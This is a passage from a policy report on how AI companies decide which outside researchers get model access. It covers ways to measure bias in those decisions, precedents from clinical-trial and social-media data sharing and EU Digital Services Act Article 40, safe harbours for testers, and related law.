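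Having an employer can even make it harder to apply. OpenAI requires individuals to use extra security that isn't available for accounts managed by an organisation. A university researcher with such an account would have to apply from a personal account or persuade the university to apply through the separate process for organisations.

An independent biologist who wants access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has no organisation for the company to vet. Anthropic's free team plan for scientists has a similar restriction, because applicants must be principal investigators, the people who lead research groups, or hold an equivalent post at an academic or nonprofit institution. But Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* invites any researcher to apply to its AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Under the programme's rules, Anthropic assesses whether the proposed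 work could speed up harmful uses of biology. The proposed work is better evidence of the danger than the applicant's employer is.

Applicants often can't find out why they failed verification. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed Daybreak verification or give details of the checks, although some applicants can try again. OpenAI also removed access from some individual members after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised but told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting back in.

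### Checking an identity and guessing a risk

An identity check establishes who a requester is, while a risk judgement predicts what they will do with access. Gatekeepers who combine the two can make a prejudice look like a security measure. For Kabelo Molefe, the fictional student from the dataset experiment, confirming student status would be part of an identity check, but guessing whether Molefe would misuse the data would be a risk judgement.

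| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this person Kabelo Molefe? | A passport and a live photo |
| Does he study at the University of Cape Town? | Confirmation from the university |
| Could his project cause serious harm? | A research plan and a review by someone who knows the field |
| Would he misuse the model? | His past conduct, and what he does once he has access |

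The requester's name and the rank of his university aren't in the table because they are poor evidence for any of the four answers. A gatekeeper who uses them to guess whether the requester is honest is practicing statistical discrimination, even if the guess is sincere.

Verification could remove one cause of that discrimination. If some professors ignored Molefe because they suspected a scam, confirming that he was a real student in Cape Town should have helped him.

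The checks can also introduce bias. Know-your-customer checks often compare names with sanctions lists, so someone who shares a name with a listed person may fail. Face-matching software can make more mistakes with some groups than others, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found when it tested many programs in 2019. OpenAI hasn't published failure rates by nationality or ethnicity, so outsiders can't tell whether its checks have either problem.

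A passport also shows the company the applicant's nationality, age and photograph, which a reviewer could use to judge the application. Where the law or a published rule makes nationality relevant, a passport is better evidence of it than a name.

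## How could bias in decisions on AI access be measured?

The experiments with scientists worked because each email went to a different person. Ibrahim and colleagues could send James Whitfield's request to 8,000 authors and Kabelo Molefe's to another 8,000, so no author saw both. If someone sent 16,000 applications to OpenAI, a small team there could compare them and would soon notice the resemblance. The applications would also compete for the same budget. A professor can share the same data with both Whitfield and Molefe, but OpenAI can't give both of them the last award in a round.

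The closest precedent comes from hiring. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictional job applications to 108 companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent eight applications per job. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. The researchers also identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated, and expected about one of the 23 to be wrongly identified.

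An AI company's access programme has one form and perhaps one round of decisions every three months, with no equivalent of 125 separate jobs. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies whose calls to applicants came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring. Centralisation wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about those companies may explain the difference. But if central offices are less biased, the gap at an AI company may be smaller than among professors, and harder to detect.

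### How many applications would it take?

The number of applications depends mostly on the size of the gap. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

applications. For the reply rates in the dataset experiment, 14.7% and 12.1%, the part in square brackets is 0.232 and the squared gap is 0.000676, which gives about 2,700 per group.

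| Success rates | Gap | Applications needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% and 12.1% | 2.6 points | About 2,700 |
| 50% and 45% | 5 points | About 1,600 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | About 400 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | About 100 |

Two groups of 2,700 make 5,400 applications, about 40% of the number OpenAI received in the first round of ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. The programmes for people who study AI are probably much smaller, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many people apply to them. An experimenter might manage to send 200 applications over a year, but could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more, nearly eight times the gap between Whitfield and Molefe. OpenAI's embedded assessments involve only four organisations, too few for any statistical test to be useful.

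The companies' own records would be far more informative. Suppose that 1,300 of the 13,000 first-round applicants worked at African universities, and that about half of all applicants passed the eligibility check. OpenAI could then detect a gap of about four percentage points between the pass rates of those applicants and everyone else, without sending any fictional applications.

### Detection, deception and reviewers' time

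Even professors might have realised they were part of an experiment. Acciai and colleagues used their fictional students' email accounts for at least 90 days beforehand, partly to keep the messages out of spam folders. They also avoided the highest- and lowest-ranked universities so that recipients would be less likely to guess the purpose.

Sending several applications to the same office makes the test easier to detect, especially if they come from a group that rarely applies. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (Balfe, Button and colleagues, 2021) showed that recipients can realize they are being tested when they get more than one message from an uncommon minority group, and that the measured discrimination then shrinks. If OpenAI rarely hears from the University of the Free State, a dozen proposals from there in one quarter would stand out.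 Reviewers who suspected a test might treat them with unusual care, leading the experimenter to wrongly conclude that the process was fair.

Identity checks would stop many fictional applicants before they reached a reviewer. An experimenter would have to get past the checks by forging documents, which is a crime, or by persuading a university to vouch for students who don't exist.

OpenAI's 2024 terms of use also require anyone who registers an account to give accurate information. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that researchers would not violate the main federal hacking law just by breaking hiring websites' terms to test for discrimination. But OpenAI could close the experimenters' accounts, which would hurt a team that also studies OpenAI's models.

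A research proposal takes much longer to review than the minute a professor needs to read an email. If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each of 5,400 applications, the work would take 1,800 hours, about a year for one person. Real applicants would wait longer, and some would lose awards to fictitious applicants. Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, want experimenters to donate time or money to the communities their study might affect, and to register the donation in advance. They expect this to discourage needlessly large studies. Here the compensation should go to real applicants, who bear more of the burden than the company does.

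Consent is another problem, because participants can withdraw. Acciai and colleagues' experiment still had plenty of data after 78 scientists withdrew, but a study of a single AI company would have none if the company withdrew after seeing an embarrassing result.

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by asking the company first. *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination* describes a field experiment on a carpooling platform, run with the platform's approval. The researchers never told participants about the experiment, partly because the platform wanted to protect its reputation. An AI company could similarly let outsiders test its reviewers, but it would have to give up any right to block the results.

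### What published grant rates could show

A company could publish the share of access requests it approves, by applicants' country and type of institution. If it also published how many applicants in each group passed the identity check, met the entry rules and won approval, outsiders could see at which stage a gap arose. The company might have to group small countries into regions so that nobody could identify an applicant.

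A gap in grant rates doesn't prove bias, because one group may have sent better proposals. So analysts usually compare applicants with similar qualifications, but *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains that adjusting for too few factors can make real differences in quality look like bias, while adjusting for too many can hide bias. For example, if a company has unfairly refused African researchers access for years, few of them will have published tests of frontier models. Comparing only applicants with the same number of published tests would then make the effect of those refusals look like a difference in merit.

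### Matched applications from real researchers

Researchers could avoid inventing people by making the experiment part of real work. Kenney and Salchak (2025), in *Accessibility and Equity in the Research Process*, needed interviews with tax professionals and international officials, so they sent each invitation as either "Mary Williams" or "Jake Miller", chosen at random. The names were aliases, but the interviews were real and wasted nobody's time. Invitations from Williams led to interviews with 16% of the people contacted, compared with 8% for Miller. With only 173 people, the 90% confidence interval for the gap ran from 0 to 16 percentage points.

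An AI version could avoid aliases by having a team with members in London and Nairobi toss a coin to choose the lead applicant, then submit the project once. Reviewers would see no duplicates, and the applicant would pass the identity check. With 200 such teams, the study could detect a 20-point gap. Recruiting that many would be hard, and the two possible leads would differ in more than location. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) notes critics' long-standing objection that real applicants from different groups may not look identical to the people judging them.

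Even inventing applicants who look identical on paper doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose reviewers expect researchers at unfamiliar universities to vary more, with more brilliant ones and more hopeless ones. A weak proposal from such a university might then do better than the same proposal from Exeter, because the applicant could turn out to be brilliant, while a strong proposal might do worse. An experiment would therefore find a penalty if it tested only strong proposals and an advantage if it tested only weak ones. Neumark's method corrects for this, but requires applications of varying quality.

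Matching also misses disadvantages that applicants have accumulated over their careers. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* (2024), the behavioural scientist Erika Kirgios points out that real Black and white job seekers in the US often don't have the same résumé, because they haven't had the same opportunities. Likewise, a company could treat identical proposals the same way and still reject most researchers from poorer universities because they have fewer publications.

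### Reviewers who know the applications are fictional

A company could ask its reviewers to score proposals they know are invented. This deceives no one and takes time only from people who have agreed to take part. The experimenter can combine names, universities and project quality at random, and ask for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, which makes small differences easier to detect. If ten reviewers each scored 40 proposals, half from each of two types of applicant, the study could detect a difference in average scores as small as a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

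Reviewers in this kind of study may discriminate less than they usually do. *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?* (Landgrave, 2021) found that US state legislators' offices discriminated against Hispanics, but less so when they believed their behaviour would become public. A study that found no gap would therefore be only weak evidence of fairness, though a gap would be strong evidence of bias.

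Giving the scores real consequences would help. In *Incentivized Resume Rating* (2019), Kessler, Low and Sullivan asked employers to rate résumés they knew were invented, then used the ratings to recommend real candidates to them. An employer who gave insincere ratings would get worse recommendations. An AI company could likewise use its reviewers' scores to choose which waiting-list applications those reviewers read next.

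### A second review with names removed

A company could take real applications it has already decided on and have other reviewers judge them without seeing the applicant's name, university or country. If applicants from Nigeria did much better in this second review, those details had probably counted against them in the first.

A peer-review experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), which Ibrahim and colleagues mention, shows how large the effect can be. When reviewers saw only a Nobel laureate's name on the manuscript, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% when they saw only an unknown early-career researcher's name and 48% when they saw no name.

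Two reviewers often disagree about the same proposal even when both see the applicant's name, so comparing the original decisions with a blind review isn't enough to measure bias. Some of the second reviewers must see the full application. Even with names removed, a project on Kiswahili or a reference to "our earlier work" can reveal where the applicant is. Blind reviewers may also lack relevant information, such as whether the applicant has done similar research. The company can reduce that problem by adding a neutral summary of the applicant's experience to the blind version.

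### Judging decisions by how the projects turn out

The methods so far compare decisions, but the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, compares what happens after approval. If 80% of the funded projects from country B succeed but only 60% of those from country A do, reviewers may have held B to a higher standard, funding only its most promising proposals while accepting weaker ones from A. The test doesn't require anyone to know how good the rejected proposals were.

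However, the test uses the average of all funded projects, whereas bias concerns the borderline cases. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how this can mislead, using examples about police searches. It can also mislead with research proposals. In the invented cases below, reviewers know each proposal's chance of success and fund those above the threshold.

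| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **The same bar for both** | | |
| Chance of success of the proposals | 60% or 20% | 90% or 20% |
| Bar | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate of funded projects | 60% | 90% |
| **A higher bar for B** | | |
| Chance of success of the proposals | 90% or 20% | 75%, 60% or 20% |
| Bar | 50% | 70% |
| Success rate of funded projects | 90% | 75% |

In the upper half, reviewers treat both countries alike, but the outcome test suggests bias against B. In the lower half, they reject proposals from B with a 60% chance of success that they would have funded from A, yet the test suggests bias against A. Simoiu and colleagues analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can be misleading in practice too.

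In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combine outcomes with grant rates. They infer that a group faces a higher bar only if its proposals are approved at a lower rate and the approved ones also turn out better. They prove that this inference is correct under the main assumption that the group's share of proposals either keeps rising or keeps falling as the chance of success rises.

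The upper half of the table breaks that assumption, because B has no proposals with a 60% chance and all of those with a 90% chance. If 50% of A's proposals and 30% of B's were strong, B would receive fewer grants but get better results, and the combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption roughly held in data on lending, law students, bail and police stops, but nobody has checked it for proposals to study AI.

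If reviewers rank the applicants, another solution is to compare neighbours on the list, as *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) suggests. An applicant ranked 41st shouldn't usually do better than the one ranked 40th. If applicants from B often outperform applicants from A who ranked one place higher, the reviewers have probably underrated B. Neighbours on a long list tend to be similar, so this comparison comes closer to the borderline than an average does.

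A company could measure bias even better by holding a lottery among the proposals that just missed the bar. If the winners from B then succeeded more often than the winners from A, reviewers had been rejecting better proposals from B. OpenAI's lottery drew from all eligible applicants, so it doesn't show how reviewers would have chosen.

All of these tests need data on outcomes, which most of the programmes Lavinda examined don't report. They also need a definition of success. Publishing a paper takes a long time, and counting the faults found would favour projects with easy targets. Projects at poorer universities may fail because their credits run out sooner or the university delays approval. That would lower the group's success rate and could hide the fact that its applicants were held to a higher standard.

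### A study that a company could run

The most practical option combines the second review with a lottery. It would suit OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit programmes for outside researchers, because applicants to both propose projects that reviewers have to judge. It wouldn't work for the eligibility check in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, because that check can't be done with the applicant's affiliation hidden.

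An outside team would run the study, with a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. It would first register which applicants it will compare. For example, it could compare applicants at large research universities in North America and western Europe with eligible applicants from everywhere else.

1. The team takes eligible applications from several past rounds, with the applicants' consent, and prepares a full version and a blind version of each. Both keep the applicant's career stage and funding, because OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* openly favours early-stage researchers with few resources.
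2. One of the company's reviewers judges the full version and another judges the blind one. The team assigns reviewers at random, and the original decisions stand.
3. The team calculates the gap in approval rates between the two groups, once for the full versions and once for the blind ones.
4. In the next round, the company funds 200 randomly chosen proposals that narrowly missed approval, 100 from each group. A panel that doesn't know who the applicants are judges the results after 18 months.

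The main measure is how much the gap in approval rates grows when reviewers can see who is applying. Suppose they approve 50% of the comparison group and 38% of other applicants when they see full applications, but 50% and 45% when they see blinded ones. The gap is 12 points when identities are visible and 5 when they are hidden, so identity accounts for 7 points. The other 5 could reflect weaker proposals or clues to identity that the team failed to remove. The team should also record scores, waiting times and how often reviewers asked for more information, since a company can treat applicants unequally without rejecting them.

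If two reviewers disagree on about 30% of applications, the team needs roughly 470 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. That means about 1,900 extra reviews, or 630 hours at 20 minutes each. One company may not get enough applications in a year, so OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pool theirs. The lottery would cost at most $200,000 in credits if each award were worth $1,000, and it could detect a 20-point gap in success rates.

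The team should also decide beforehand what result would count as evidence against bias. The result should rule out an effect large enough to matter. Failing to find a significant effect isn't enough, since a small study will usually miss one even if it exists. If the 95% confidence interval showed that seeing the applicant's identity disadvantages the second group by less than 10 points, and that group's borderline projects did no better than the comparison group's, that would be good evidence against substantial bias by these reviewers. With 470 applications per group, a company whose reviewers ignored identity would have about an 80% chance of meeting the 10-point standard.

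Even a clear result would hold only for people who applied and met the entry rules. It would not cover invitations, such as those to embedded assessors. For invitations, a company could record every organisation it considered and why it chose or rejected each one.

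## What rules would make access fairer without weakening security?

Some companies that hold medical data have let outsiders decide who may use it. In 2011, critics accused Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, of funding studies that exaggerated the benefits of its bone-growth product, Infuse. Medtronic gave Yale University its trial data and $2.5 million, and let Yale choose two teams to reanalyse the data, so the company couldn't pick reviewers who were likely to agree with it. Two years later, both teams reported that Infuse gave patients little or no benefit over an ordinary bone graft.

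### Trial data and genetic data

Yale's scheme became the YODA Project, which now handles requests for several companies' trial data. In 2014, Johnson & Johnson gave it the final say over who could use the data from its drug trials. A company that does this can no longer turn away a critic. Researchers may use the data to check a published result or study a subgroup of patients, but not for a lawsuit or a commercial project. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, the request must come from a principal investigator with an institutional affiliation, so a researcher without one still can't apply.

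Vivli, a platform that shares trial data from many companies and universities, gives these contributors more control. Each sets its own data-sharing policy, and a request that falls outside the policy fails. Vivli publishes these refusals. By April 2026 they included a proposal on Crohn's disease, which needed three Pfizer studies, and a planned Cochrane review of treatments for fatigue, which needed two Takeda studies. Cochrane reviews are among the most respected summaries of medical evidence, so a good reputation evidently doesn't override a company's policy. Vivli's list gives the company, the proposal and the reason, but not the applicant's country or institution, so outsiders can't use it to look for bias.

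Committees of staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) control access to dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. Applicants must hold a post equivalent to tenure-track professor or senior scientist, and an official at their institution must co-sign the request. Rejected applicants can revise their requests and try again. NIH publishes the names and institutions of approved users, but this list doesn't show who was refused.

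Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries from its controlled-access data. A committee can no longer approve a proposal from a geneticist in Shanghai, even one it might have approved before.

### Meta's data at a university

The Social Media Archive (SOMAR) at the University of Michigan shares data about social media, some of it from Meta. Researchers can download the less sensitive datasets. They can use others, including data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, only in a "virtual data enclave", a secure computer system they reach remotely.

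| | Download | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher's degree | None required | PhD or another terminal degree |
| Ethics review documents | For some datasets | Always |
| Experience with sensitive data | For some datasets | Always |
| Contract signed by the institution | For some datasets | Required for most datasets, including the election study |
| Where the data stay | The researcher's own computer | The enclave |

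Institutions and the University of Michigan usually complete the contract within six weeks, but it can take three months. If an institution's lawyers want to change the wording, the researcher may wait several more weeks.

For every dataset, SOMAR requires the lead researcher to belong to an academic institution or a nonprofit that does research, and to write from an institutional email address. It would therefore have rejected both James Whitfield and Kabelo Molefe, who wrote from Gmail accounts. It also doesn't accept LinkedIn or GitHub pages as proof of affiliation, whereas Anthropic once asked alignment researchers for them.

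Meta keeps a larger role in its Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. Researchers apply through Meta's system and can then work in either SOMAR's enclave or one that Meta provides.

### Asking a regulator

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators decide who may study the unpublished data of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

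Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, which can be a university or a nonprofit. They must be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as harm to elections or children. They don't have to be based in the EU, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026).

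The regulator has about 80 working days to answer an application. If it approves, it orders the company to supply the data. The company can then ask for changes, which takes up to 30 days, and mediation can add another 65. Tech Policy Press puts the maximum at 175 working days, or close to nine months.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. Two members had already taken part in a trial run of the procedure.

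The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team hadn't explained well enough why it needed the data, how it would keep the data secure or what it would publish. It also hadn't shown that it was free of commercial interests. It failed to prove that its members worked at universities because it had sent documents in a language the regulator didn't accept.

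No applicant seems to have obtained access by the autumn. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official confirmed that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller told the conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

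One report contradicts this. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to investigate Google's AI-written search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* announces only that AlgorithmWatch is requesting the data, so Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook a request for an approval.

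Someone who applied on the first day should have had the data by about early July, even if every step took as long as the deadlines allowed. The likely explanation for the delay is that regulators ask applicants for more information, often several times. Irish law allows this at any point before the decision, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). A deadline protects applicants much less if the gatekeeper can keep declaring the application incomplete.

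### Fairer decisions or more paperwork?

Unlike a student ignored by a professor, Goanta and Iamnitchi got a formal review. They learned which conditions they had failed, published the list for others and could have challenged the decision in court. Their rejection also suggests that being an established academic doesn't guarantee access.

When companies decide who gets access, approval rates can differ widely. Under another part of Article 40, platforms handle requests for public data themselves. Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The two companies may have received different kinds of requests, but a difference this large suggests that a researcher's chances depend heavily on which company holds the data. A regulator that applies the same conditions to both could reduce that difference, though researchers would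 not benefit if it rejected every application.

The paperwork is easier for institutions with specialist staff. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's data protection, information security and legal officers from the start. Few researchers know all these people, and some institutions have no such staff. Partners at different universities may also need contracts with each other. According to Bruns, applicants must meet ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and apply separately for each platform.

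Even the language rule can disadvantage EU applicants compared with people outside the EU. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, assesses documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Universities in Exeter and Cape Town already have their documents in English, while a university in Warsaw may have to translate them.

Nobody appears to have compared success rates by country before and after any of these systems introduced formal review, so we can't tell whether access became more equal overall. Judging by the rules, much of the inequality seems to have moved from decisions on individual requests to the requirements for applying. A PhD student can't lead an application to dbGaP or to SOMAR's enclave, whatever their name or university, but can join a qualified researcher's project. This may be fairer than emailing a professor for data if the student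 has a willing supervisor, but it's probably worse for an independent researcher, because a professor might have said yes.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept a high burden of proof for approval because the data concern some of Europe's most serious vulnerabilities. They also regret taking up the regulator's time with an application that wasn't ready.

### Criteria and reasons for AI applicants

The easiest reform is to publish the criteria for access. Thorpe and colleagues explain that DANS, a Dutch national data repository, has a guidebook and a template that help researchers write down who may use their data and how they will decide. An AI company could do the same for each of its programmes. It would also need to say what evidence it accepts from people who have no institutional affiliation, such as earlier tests or a reference from someone who has worked with them.

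The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with two security agencies to write the criteria for the US government's list of trusted partners. It also proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's tests of frontier models. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money. Their checks would add time and expense, which matters when a company is waiting to release a model, but the federation considers the burden manageable.

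Reasons for refusal take more work to provide than criteria because someone has to give them to every unsuccessful applicant. Vivli shows that a short category can be enough to tell people whether to revise a proposal or apply elsewhere. If a reviewer took one minute to choose a category for each of the 13,000 people who applied to OpenAI's first round for academics, it would take about 217 hours, a modest amount of time for a company of OpenAI's size.

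Developers could object that a detailed reason for refusal would help an attacker get past the next check. To avoid this, they could tell the applicant only that the refusal was on security grounds and have a second reviewer examine the full reason. The second reviewer should see the evidence but not the applicant's name, unless the concern is about who the applicant is.

Published criteria and reasons for decisions would mainly prevent unanswered requests and make prejudice harder to disguise, but they wouldn't make a bad rule fair. SOMAR openly states that the lead researcher needs a terminal degree for enclave data, and that openness doesn't help a skilled researcher whose highest degree is a bachelor's.

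### Letting someone else choose

Longpre and colleagues suggest that AI companies let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise researchers' accounts. An independent body could instead run the whole selection, as YODA does for Johnson & Johnson's trial data. A researcher who had criticised OpenAI would then have less reason to fear that their next application would be rejected, and knowing an OpenAI employee would help applicants less.

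AI already has a small precedent for independent selection. When the US government launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects such as AI safety. The pilot was open only to researchers at US institutions, so the selection process still excluded most of the world.

A selection body that is independent of the company can still be unfair. Academics would probably do much of the reviewing, and Huber and colleagues found that a famous name can sway them. The body should therefore judge the research plan before it sees who wrote it. Companies should also work with several bodies, including some outside North America and Europe, so that no single panel's preferences decide who gets access. Each body would need paid staff and reviewers who understand AI safety, but many people with that expertise work for the companies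 or know people who do.

The developer's best objection is that it would bear the consequences if the body chose badly. Platforms made a similar complaint about Article 40, arguing that researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data, but Bruns notes that the same companies regularly sell such data.

Article 40 contains a useful compromise. A platform can ask the regulator to change an order if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. But it must then propose another way to give the researcher suitable data. The same rule could apply to AI companies. If a company considered a request to retrain a model too dangerous, it would have to offer an alternative, such as running the researcher's experiment itself and handing over the results.

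The company might still use its veto too often. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that under the Irish procedure, a platform can appeal against an order, ask for changes and seek mediation. Each step protects the platform from the regulator's mistakes, but a wealthy company can also use it to exhaust a small research team.

### A safe harbour for testers

Access programmes judge people before they start work. A safe harbour depends less on reputation because it protects anyone who tests a released model responsibly. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting faults. They also want companies to promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to give them a transparent way to get the accounts back.

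One of the co-authors, the film artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney while showing that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Longpre and colleagues report that fear of such suspensions also leads researchers who never lose an account to choose milder tests, wait for others to go first, or share their findings only with close contacts. Newcomers then have fewer examples to follow, because the people who know which tests a company tolerates don't publish that information.

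The main risk is that criminals can also call themselves researchers. A company can't always wait to see what someone does with instructions for making a virus, so it needs the power to suspend an account immediately. The rules could then require it to give the user an explanation and a quick appeal to someone outside the company. The user would have to show what they were testing, how they stored the results and whether they reported any fault they found, which is better evidence of good faith than a university email address.

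If companies protect only people whom a university or nonprofit has approved, they may exclude the independent testers who most need protection. Under such a rule, Midjourney users like Southen would need an academic sponsor before they could safely document what the software does. The right to appeal should therefore be open to everyone.

A safe harbour doesn't give anyone access to a model's weights or unpublished safety evaluations, and it doesn't help people who can't afford to use the model. But it could benefit most AI researchers who rely on ordinary accounts, without a company having to choose among them.

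### Secure rooms and remote experiments

If researchers who need deeper access work in an environment that the developer controls, their background should matter less. Yet SOMAR requires more credentials for its enclave than for its downloads. It has a reason to, because the enclave data are more sensitive, but it means the extra security doesn't let more people in.

AI companies could deliberately make the opposite choice. For example, a company might require an institution's signature before sending any files, but let an independent researcher run approved code remotely after an identity check and a review of the experiment. Someone would have to check the code beforehand and the results afterwards. The company would also need to supply the computers, and researchers would need enough time to correct mistakes and repeat tests.

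Developers can reasonably object that remote access could still leak secrets about the model. They can limit how much data leaves the system, although a strict limit may prevent the research that remote access is meant to support. They may require researchers to visit in person for the most sensitive work, which puts distant teams at a disadvantage.

Britain has used SafePods to reduce a similar problem. These are small secure rooms at universities around the country where researchers can use sensitive data held elsewhere. A room in Nairobi could spare Kenyan evaluators a long stay in San Francisco. US export rules or company policy might still prevent them from examining some models there, and a room used by only a few teams would be expensive.

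### Money without a patron

Access is of little use to someone who can't pay for the experiments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* warns that free access can let more people take part while making them more dependent on the provider. It proposes giving evaluators control over what they study, how they study it, what they publish and whether they can continue, which API credits do little to provide.

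Grants that cover the whole project would help more. They should fund equal amounts of testing, not equal dollar amounts, because tests in languages such as Kiswahili use more tokens. If those tests cost 50% more than tests in English, 100 projects that would each need $1,000 in English would need an extra $50,000 in total. Because AI companies charge in dollars, a project with a budget in another currency can also afford less testing if that currency falls against the dollar.

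Researchers without institutional support need computing power, but they also need someone to sign contracts, hold data securely and arrange ethics reviews. A shared office could do this for many of them at once. GESIS already advises people who want to apply under Article 40. An office that accepted legal responsibility would need insurance and would have to turn away people it considered too risky, which would make it another gatekeeper.

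AI companies can help fund research without choosing who receives the money. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million with several charitable donors, and initially had an outside nonprofit administer it. Companies may prefer to give credits for using their own models, because credits cost them less than the listed price and attract researchers to those models. This is a good reason for a separate fund to pay for work on whichever model best suits the research question.

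### What the law requires now

The strongest existing commitment to outside testing is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for evaluators and found none. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. This would give unknown evaluators a chance, but companies can choose another method.

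Signatories promise outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including its reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate over what evaluators publish, as long as the evaluators don't endanger the public, misuse people's data or break the company's rules for disclosing faults. This promise resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers only evaluators the company has admitted, not everyone with an account. The company also decides, at least initially, how many evaluators are enough.

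American state laws give outside researchers less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess their models' risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but it does not require them to give access to researchers they have turned away.

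Article 40 may soon let some researchers request data about ChatGPT from a regulator instead of from OpenAI. The EU classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers will then be able to request unpublished data about the risks ChatGPT poses and how well OpenAI reduces them. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so these researchers will probably deal with the same regulator as Goanta and Iamnitchi.

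It isn't clear how much vetted researchers can ask for. ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the rules could also cover the chat function as a "related system". If regulators agree, researchers might be able to request OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers. OpenAI could ask to withhold details on security grounds, but it would have to offer an alternative. The law also lets researchers without vetted status collect public data, but this will be less useful for ChatGPT than for social media, because most chatbot conversations are private.
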